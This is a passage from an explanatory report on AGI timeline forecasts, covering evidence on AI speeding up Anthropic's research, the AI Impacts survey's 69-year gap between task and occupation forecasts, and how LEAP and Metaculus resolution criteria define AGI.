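| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift from each extra point on the capabilities index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
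| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does stay on trend | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The group also used a toy model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", meaning runaway progress without extra compute. This condition assumes the disputed point, that the loop speeds up with compute fixed. Cotra gets a similar result from a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds.

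Filtering makes sense if the model is sound and the world is one of its unlikely cases. But a result that the model gave less than a 4% chance is also a reason to think the model is wrong. If it is wrong, the few runs that match the result are a poor guide to what comes next. The filtered date moves later when the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November are growing even faster.

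The other methods mostly rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the company's figures are unrepresentative or too high, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. The forecasters say METR's study influenced them more than any other evidence.

### How much faster researchers work

Cotra found support for her figure of a tenfold uplift in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat. Staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the reported speedup had reached 12-fold. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

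Whether that number is believable depends on what it means. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold "serial labour acceleration" as AI helping a company as much as if its technical staff worked four hours for every hour that passes, at everything they do. By this definition, a researcher who writes code four times as fast but spends as long in meetings as before has a much smaller uplift. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic the fourfold uplift its staff had reported in April.

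Tadepalli tests such figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's formula, losing an uplift of *u* reduces progress as much as cutting experiment compute by a factor of *u*^(0.55/0.45). The table shows what that implies.

| Serial labour acceleration | Share of experiment compute worth giving up to keep AI |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | About 30% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 7 | 91% |
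| 12 | 95% |

Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would give up 91% of their experiment compute, let alone 95%. By the same reasoning, a sevenfold uplift would make AI worth more to the company than 98% of its researchers. He also suspects that asking people for a multiple inflates their answers, because those who say they are 12 times as productive might not say they are 1,100% more productive.

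When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. But the researchers were comparing the best current AI with an older one, not with working unaided. If GPT-5.2 was already making them 1.5 times as productive, for instance, their total uplift would be nearly 2, which is still far below 12.

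A wider survey by METR (2026) also gave modest figures. The typical respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.4- to 2-fold, though the median estimate for speed was threefold. METR expects speed estimates to overstate the gain in value, since people may use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

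Counting code is a way to measure productivity without relying on people's impressions. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) argues that even so, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

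Controlled trials give better evidence, but they cover much less of the job. An earlier METR study found that AI sped people up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

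That is a large gain from a newer model on real AI research work. The uplift over working without AI could be higher, but this result doesn't measure it. Because the task had a fixed goal and an easily measured result, researchers who also have to decide what to work on would probably gain less.

### More experiments or more productive researchers

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks this growth in experiment compute was probably about as important as AI labour. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to give them more compute so that they aren't left waiting for results. Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend.

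If Anthropic has twice as much experiment compute as the trend would predict, Greenblatt's formula gives a 1.24-fold speedup in overall progress without any help from AI. The extra compute also greatly reduces the labour uplift needed to explain METR's result. With software accounting for two-thirds of progress, a total speedup of 1.9 requires a labour uplift of about 4.7 if experiment compute is on trend, but only 2.7 if it is twice the trend. Neither figure accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after allowing for extra experiment compute.

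Forecasters need to separate the acceleration that came from AI labour from the acceleration that came from extra compute. A better model can supply more labour as soon as it is ready, but more compute requires chips, electricity and money. If half the acceleration came from compute, better models alone can't keep that half growing. The 80% could still be defended by counting the extra compute as an effect of AI, since Anthropic may have added it only because AI made its researchers more productive.

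OpenAI expects bottlenecks. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments by September, but it said overall progress probably wouldn't increase as much. The August version of the AI Futures Model already includes one bottleneck, the time it takes to train a new model before a better method can have any effect, which slows the takeoff somewhat. METR, by contrast, found no obvious bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

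Tadepalli had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead of Google DeepMind because their better internal models would speed up their research. Then DeepMind's Gemini 4 models nearly caught up, although DeepMind's internal data looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli accepts that the companies' internal models may still be further apart than their public ones.

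### From well-specified tasks to judgment

The 1.9 measures progress on benchmarks, which mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. METR is unsure how well these scores reflect broader ability, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the tests. Evidence from everyday work is less impressive. Naam calculates that the *AI 2027* scenario implies an 80% time horizon more than 100 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and Google. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, so the company could be far ahead of both.

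An SAR also has to decide which research is worth doing. The forecasters' best evidence on this is a preliminary result from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks whose answers can be checked. Extending the trend in research taste to an SAR assumes that this skill carries over to questions that nobody can settle quickly. The newest models are only borderline on METR's own judgment tasks, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

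METR found that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, reaches the same conclusion by extrapolating Anthropic's own figures on automation. He calculates that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. His projection holds only if the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those already done, and companies probably automate the easy ones first.

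OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, it found that its agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These findings are compatible, because an AI can complete some long tasks and still fail at many short ones, but the failures would matter to a company that wanted to replace its researchers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the one it describes would work under human supervision, which is a weaker milestone than an SAR.

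### If companies slow down

The forecast of an SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and by November that was no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down that month. Neither call was binding, and a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead.

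Lifland and colleagues do not want the condition in their forecast to be met. They argue that companies are not on track to make an SAR safe, and that an early date makes it urgent to pause or slow frontier development. If companies or governments did so and no SAR appeared in 2027, that would not make the forecast wrong, but nobody could then test it directly.

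## The survey of 2,778 AI researchers: two wordings, 69 years apart

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. It got 2,778 responses, making it the largest survey of the field at the time. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and nobody has fully explained why they are 69 years apart.

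### Who answered, and what they answered

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of those people took part. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents got $50 for about 16 minutes' work.

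The survey assigned questions at random. Of the usable answers, 1,714 were about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 were about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which means that all occupations are "fully automatable", so that machines could do them without human help, better and more cheaply than people. Under both definitions, respondents were asked to ignore advantages that people have just by being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

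Both wordings set a higher bar than most meanings of AGI. They include physical work such as wiring a house, and they require machines to do the work more cheaply than people as well as better. The meaning of HLMI has also changed. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012–13, it meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Any difference between that survey's dates and 2047 would partly reflect the change in definition.

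AI Impacts had asked nearly the same questions twice before, in 2022 and in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The gap between tasks and occupations appeared every time:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
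| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

### Why are jobs so much later than tasks?

HLMI seems to imply FAOL, so FAOL should come no later. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job, such as examining patients, operating on them, and deciding when not to operate. They can then do the job, unless something in it isn't a task. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discussed the gap between the two forecasts under the heading "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL". The journal version changed the heading to "Differences between HLMI and FAOL", and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

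One possibility is that respondents thought the question about jobs was about deployment as well as capability. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which people have stopped working, and the 2017 paper on the first survey described the question as one that "emphasized consequences for employment". Sarma and colleagues, in a report that language models mostly drafted but people checked, write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition rules that out. Some respondents hurrying through the survey probably made the same mistake. Still, a 69-year rollout would be very slow, even slower than the electrification of American factories. Cost doesn't explain the gap, because both definitions require machines to be cheaper than human workers.

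The questions that came before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. So they had a very hard job in mind when they reached FAOL. The people who got the HLMI question did not answer these questions first, and may have pictured machines doing nearly everything.

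Forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether AI must do "nearly everything" or "everything". In a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI being able to do 90% of human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. The AI Impacts data also provide weak evidence that respondents dated FAOL by thinking of the hardest job. Among people asked for years, the date for the last job moved about 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the date for FAOL moved about 38 years earlier, after trimming extreme answers. Both figures are very uncertain.

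But thinking about the last job can't fully explain the gap. In the 2023 results, the forecast dates for the jobs of AI researcher and surgeon are both later than the date for HLMI, and respondents gave those dates before they were asked about the last job. The forecasts therefore imply that machines will be able to do every task, including all the tasks of AI research, some years before they can do the job of an AI researcher. The word "occupation" seems to lead respondents to give later dates even for a single job.

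A survey of the American public found a similar pattern. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Both views can be true, but they suggest that people find it easier to imagine a machine doing something brilliant than doing a job they know in detail.

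Careless reading probably also contributes, and it may affect HLMI more than FAOL. One of the survey's separate milestones was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents dated it later than HLMI, which is inconsistent if "every task" is meant literally. The FAOL date, 2116, is more consistent with the rest of the survey because it comes after every individual job and task on the list.

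The earlier date also has some support. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending each answer at a constant pace gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, each answer covers only the respondent's own area, and HLMI would not arrive until the areas furthest behind reached human level.

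Finally, only respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Those answering the FAOL question could allow for wars, disasters or bans. This difference can't account for much of the gap. The forecast probability by 2051 is above 50% for HLMI and about 20% for FAOL. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to think there was at least a 60% chance that something would disrupt science badly enough to prevent automation by 2051.

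Papers that report a date from the survey usually give only the one for HLMI. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked 20 papers that cited the preprint. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

### A year or a probability

The survey had another difference in wording, which has nothing to do with what AI can do. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for HLMI, because of a mistake carried over from an earlier survey). These are the median raw answers that Adamczewski reports:

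| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who had to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those who had to name a probability put it 40 years away. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the waits were 17 and 34 years, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. The data don't show which wording better captures what researchers believe, or whether they had a settled belief before someone asked. Asking for the year of a 50% chance may encourage people to assume that such a year exists and isn't extremely far off.

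The gap between tasks and jobs appears in both halves of the table, so this effect doesn't cause it. But the two effects add up. A journalist looking at only one corner of the table could report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people at everything in 20 years (top left) or that they see a 10% chance of it in 50 years (bottom right).

### From 2,778 people to one curve

To combine the two forms of the question, Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a full probability curve. They used a gamma distribution, which starts at the present and has a long tail of late dates. Two numbers fix the shape of a gamma curve, so it can match two of a person's answers but usually not all three. Some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but their fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski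 used curves that match all three answers.

How the curves are combined matters more. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and their "50% date" is the year when that average reaches 50%. Averaging the dates themselves would not have given a useful result. With "never" counted as 100 million years, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

Suppose one respondent is certain the milestone will arrive in 2040, another is certain of 2070, and a third says never. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives 33% from 2040 and 67% from 2070 onward. Taking the median instead gives zero until 2070 and 100% from then on. Both methods put the 50% date at 2070, but the average passes 20% in 2040 and never reaches 80%, while the median passes both levels in 2070.

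In the real data, too, the choice between mean and median makes little difference to the 50% dates but a great deal to the range around them. Using the mean, the FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051 and doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents thinks FAOL will practically never happen.

The year 2116 also matches few respondents' own views. When Adamczewski plotted each respondent's probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large group near zero and another near 100%. The average passes 50% around the time the two groups are about equal in size. The groups may disagree about AI, or they may have read the question differently, with one thinking of what machines could do and the other of a world without jobs. The HLMI answers split less sharply.

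Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, gives them equal weight and uses medians. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He prefers to quote the range and leave out the middle date, which seems wise, because if the two groups of respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast for either event. The range also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

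### Thirteen years and forty-eight

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between, so it makes sense that researchers changed their minds. But their forecasts for the 32 specific tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those forecasts moved later.

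Over one year, the forecast date for a typical task moved one year earlier, while the date for every task (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for every job (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. It is hard to see why a year's news should shift the long-range forecasts so much more. In the previous six years, which included the arrival of large language models, the HLMI date had moved by only one year, and the FAOL date had moved 26 years later. The long-range answers probably reflect a general sense of how fast AI is moving more than an estimate of the work that remains.

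Chance also explains some of the larger shift, because only 202 people answered the FAOL question in 2022. Among those asked for years, the confidence interval for the change runs from 13 to 62 years. For HLMI it runs from about 8 to 17 years, so that change is real even if its size is uncertain. Adding new conferences to the 2023 sample made little difference, because researchers who published there gave dates similar to everyone else's.

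AI Impacts ran a later survey in 2024, which would help show whether the dates have settled. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", replying to a question in AlexChalk's (2025) *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* In October, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed them as "coming soon", and they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026. The 2047 date that people quote as the view of AI researchers is therefore based on opinions from 2023.

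### Does publishing in AI make someone a good forecaster?

Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The survey's 39 shorter-term tasks offer a way to check how much expertise in AI helps with forecasting. Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

The researchers gave each of two milestones at least a 50% chance by 2028: AI building a payment-processing website from scratch, and AI fine-tuning a language model by itself. AI has very likely reached both early, since the best models can now finish programming tasks that take a person a work week.

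Respondents also seem to have been too cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that within two years of the survey, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. However, the Olympiad is for school students, and the survey asked about the Putnam, a harder undergraduate contest.

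Some respondents misjudged what AI could already do. A commenter on *scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* complained that the 2022 respondents gave five years for several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and for at least one that AI had already reached. AI Impacts keeps old tasks in the survey to compare answers over time. The right answer for a task AI can already do is zero years, and respondents who gave a later date were out of touch with progress outside their own area.

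Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated it, but by less than superforecasters and the public did. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Knowing the field seems to help with forecasts over a year or two, but no one can yet check whether it helps over 24 years, let alone 93. Within the survey, neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to respondents' HLMI dates.

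### Who didn't answer

The results are also representative only if the 85% of people contacted who didn't take part have similar views. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond.

The survey underrepresents industry researchers, which could make its dates too late. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the top AI companies. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect a Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030, more than twice the share among the public. But most industry researchers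 do not work at companies like Anthropic, and the survey of 2,778 researchers found no significant link between most personal characteristics and the date given for HLMI.

The survey found that people who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than others, and that researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Correcting for the lower response rate would make the forecast date less than a year earlier, a much smaller change than those caused by wording.

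Enthusiasts could bias a survey in the other direction. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that AGI specialists were the keenest to complete Müller and Bostrom's survey, and that only 29 of its 170 respondents were leading AI researchers. AI Impacts avoided much of this bias by keeping its invitation vague and paying respondents. Only 7.6% of its respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample but also means that most of the answers came from people who had not thought much about the question.

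The assumption that science continues without disruption has become less safe since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. If they got their way, the assumption would probably fail, and the HLMI forecast, which depends on it, would no longer apply.

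### The AAAI question about scaling

Another widely quoted figure comes from the AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The figure doesn't include a date, though people who doubt that AGI is close often treat it as a forecast.

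Getting a late date from it requires the further premise that researchers won't find the missing methods soon. It also requires a view on what counts as a current method. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute are borderline cases, so two people who expect exactly the same systems could give opposite answers to the question if one calls these methods scaling and the other calls them something new.

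The answer also doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts survey. Its respondents thought that slower falls in the price of computing would have held back the past decade's progress more than cuts to funding, data, research effort or algorithms. Someone can believe that computing power drove most of the progress so far and that AGI also needs something else. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 could be among the 76% if they also expected another invention as important as the transformer before then.

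## The LEAP panel and Metaculus: how the rule for settling a question defines AGI

The answers to the AAAI question can't be scored because they carry no date. Forecasting panels and tournaments score their members, so they need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether and when a forecast has come true. In a forecast about AGI, these rules serve as the definition of AGI. They can include conditions that have little to do with an AI's capabilities, such as a vote or an old video game.

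### An AGI that most panelists have to recognise

For LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

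The word "every" makes this definition demanding. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but fell short as a psychotherapist would not be AGI. But the AI can leave a tenth of each occupation's tasks to people, and it still qualifies if it costs $250 to do what a person does for $50. Many employers would keep the person, so the panel's AGI could arrive without eliminating any occupation.

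A footnote to the institute's post instead describes the target as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher standard than the main text's 90th-percentile professional. The footnote also omits the main text's cost limit. Its definition is closer to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI than to the main text's criteria, and a panelist who had it in mind would have been forecasting when AI would meet a harder target.

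Under either wording, the panelists forecast whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year. They did not forecast when it will exist. The post's heading leaves out this distinction and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A vote is a practical substitute for a test, since nobody is likely to compare an AI with 90th-percentile workers in hundreds of occupations. But LEAP is a three-year project planned to run through 2028, and it is unclear who would vote in 2050.

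A forecast of the panel's vote can be higher or lower than the forecaster's own probability of AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the panel will have agreed by 2050 that AGI exists. If they think the panel would never vote too early but would fail to agree 20% of the time when AGI did exist, their own probability of AGI by then must be 50%. If they think the panel would always recognise AGI but would have a 10% chance of declaring it when it did not exist, their own probability must be about 33%.

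Multiplying the experts' median answers gives 20% by 2039, that same 40% by 2050, and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts the overall median at about 2057, seven years later than the date in the heading. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

Multiplying group medians like this is a simplification, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the medians gives 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers first gives a median that ranges from 30% to 47.5%, depending on how the answers are paired. Without the individual answers, 2057 is a rough figure.

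### Votes reported as probabilities

The institute had already run into trouble with a question about votes. In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of panelists would later choose each description as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The institute reported this share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

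Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panelist might be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 30% of the others to call it rapid. Another might see a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody does. The institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average share they expect, so both should answer 30%, even though the first panelist sees no chance of rapid progress.

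The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report in late 2025. In the revised version, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The revision can't correct the answers themselves, because some panelists had probably misread the question too. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had.

The institute defended asking about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it a result to score forecasts against. People already disagreed about the slow scenario, with some telling the institute that it had happened and one critic thinking it described something close to AGI. The critics suggested asking each panelist for a personal probability as well as a forecast of the vote, which would have shown what panelists believed while still letting the institute score their forecasts.

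The 2026 question about AGI asks for the probability of a majority, which avoids the confusion over shares, but it still doesn't ask panelists for their own view.

The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament relied on one person's judgment to settle its question about AGI. Participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. When the organisers asked superforecasters about AGI directly, they gave it a 13% chance by 2070. Taken literally, these forecasts imply that Bostrom was more likely to affirm AGI by 2050 than AGI was to exist by 2070.

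The direct question described cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the economy as much as that would, and Bostrom might accept something less as AGI. But the superforecasters' answers varied between questions even within the follow-up survey. About 26% of them thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not. About 38% agreed with the plain statement that AGI will arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072, and the two extra years can hardly explain the difference.

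### Two lists of tests

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, settles its AGI questions by a list of tests instead of a vote. It has separate questions about "weakly general" and "general" AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the easier one, dates from January 2020 and requires a system that can pass four tests, all easy for a typical graduate. The tests in the harder question only have to be possible for some people.

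| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects: at least 75% in each and 90% on average |
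| Mathematics and code | SAT mathematics at the 75th percentile, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | APPS, a set of programming problems: 90% right at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or do something equivalent |

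To count as AGI on Metaculus, a single unified system has to pass four tests. The Decoder, a news site, notes that it must also be able to explain what it does. Unlike LEAP's AGI, it doesn't have to be on sale, and its running costs don't matter.

Current AI meets most of the easier list. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a count by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. By February he considered every test but the Atari game passed: the Winograd schemas by GPT-3, SAT mathematics by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. Without the game, weakly general AI would, by his count, have arrived with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. A strict judge might dispute this count, because outsiders can't easily check that a model trained on much of the internet saw fewer than ten SAT exams.

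The two benchmarks on the harder list are probably no longer an obstacle, since the best models can finish programming tasks that take a person a work week. The Turing test and the model car are harder to judge. To pass two hours of hostile questioning, an AI has to hide whatever it does better or faster than people, and most developers don't want that in a product. Assembling the car requires a robot with good hands, while the other three tests listed by Longterm Wiki need only software. The car test alone could keep the question open long after an AI had met LEAP's definition, which excludes physical work.

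The community's median dates have moved a long way while the tests stayed the same:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| February 2025 | 2026 | – | – |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
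| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

A forecast can change a lot even when the definition stays fixed. The largest change came around the release of ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that within about a year, the date for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, and the date for weakly general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026.

Between February 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for the easier question slipped by about two years, even though AI was advancing faster than most people had predicted. The median was once 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market on Manifold. That day passed without the question resolving. One trader in the Manifold market was betting against weak AGI because of the requirements for a unified system and for playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game. The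 date now probably depends less on what AI can do than on whether anyone trains a leading model on that game and publishes the result. Both questions were still open later in 2026, when the middle half of the forecast for the easier one ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

Metaculus users also estimate how long the first superintelligence will take after weak AGI, and their median is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI, which must be able to pass an exam and build a model car. Adding medians is crude, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the order makes sense only if "general AI" means an AI that meets the listed requirements, including robotics, rather than AGI in the usual sense.

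The tests could also be too easy. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question's criteria word for word, and Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether the system that meets them will deserve the name AGI. Traders put the chance that the tests are too easy at 76%. There were only seven of them, so this is weak evidence, but an AI could pass the four tests and still be unable to learn a new job. Forecasters who notice this have to choose between predicting when an AI will pass the tests and predicting what the question's title suggests, and the median combines both kinds of forecast.

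Forecasts in the 2022 tournament differed widely from those on Metaculus, even though the definitions were similar. The tournament's question about "advanced AI" used the conversation, knowledge and programming tests from the harder Metaculus question, but replaced the car task with *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar places its difficulty between that of the two Metaculus questions. At the time, Metaculus users gave 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one, so their date for advanced AI should fall between the two. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2060, which is at least twenty years later, and the definition doesn't explain that difference.

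### "AGI 2027" without a rule

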